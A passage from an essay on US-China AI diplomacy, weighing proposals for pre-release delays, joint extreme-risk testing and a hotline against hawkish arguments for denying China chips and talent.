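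The Soviet refusal of a freeze in 1964 supports this view. But the first limits on missiles came 23 years after the first Soviet bomb, so a country that matches a rival's breakthrough may still wait a long time for an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive expected others to reproduce Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months, but American laboratories would keep improving their models during that time. If both countries keep advancing, China could match every American model in turn and still be seven months behind.

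In the meantime, *Before parity* suggests that whenever a new model clearly surpasses the state of the art, its owner should give others time to repair their defences, and that China should promise to do the same if one of its own models gets ahead. It also proposes that Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to check the software of a few important Chinese companies. This would meet part of the request that Anthropic refused in Singapore, and would give Beijing some direct evidence of what Mythos can do without handing over the model. *Before parity* concedes that waiting is risky, because the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage.

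*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two countries can hold a narrow conversation about the most extreme AI risks without settling who is ahead. They would start with how to test for those risks. They could compare ways of organising red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without sharing their prompts or any dangerous knowledge of biology. Singer would reject any bargain that traded chips for safety promises.

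Singer's best evidence that this has become possible is a Chinese evaluation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. A Chinese official who distrusts everything Anthropic publishes can still trust results from a laboratory in Shanghai. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly suggests in The Economist that if both sides read the same technical papers, each may take sensible precautions without a treaty. In 2024, Sullivan thought Chinese leaders felt much less urgency than he did, but in May 2026 he said their sense of urgency had risen.

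The difficulty is agreeing on which dangers are shared. The August post demanded a say in this and accused Washington of turning its own safety rules into rules for everyone. Even when both sides agree on a danger, sharing information about it may not be safe, because, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes, data used to monitor AI safety are hard to separate from data that help to develop AI. He also thinks that history shows real progress only after a tragic accident. If he is right, a demonstration like Mythos, which frightened people but didn't publicly hurt anyone, may not be enough to produce more than a hotline.

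Dodge and Hochberg, writing in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, oppose negotiating limits on AI with China. They think China wants limits because it is behind, would gain if everyone else slowed down, and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They say inspectors would struggle to catch violations because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 accusation that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. They recommend denying China chips, software and talent for as long as possible.

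The worry about unequal enforcement is serious, and nothing agreed in 2026 addresses it. But the claim that China is eager for limits doesn't fit well with the record of the bilateral talks. If China had hoped to trap the United States in an agreement, it would have had little reason to change the subject in Geneva or set conditions in August. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Beijing prefers to pursue limits through the international AI organisation it proposed in 2025, where it would have more influence over the rules. Even then, their objection applies mainly to treaties that restrict what a country may build. A hotline would not restrict either country, and if China lied on it, the United States would be about as badly informed as before.
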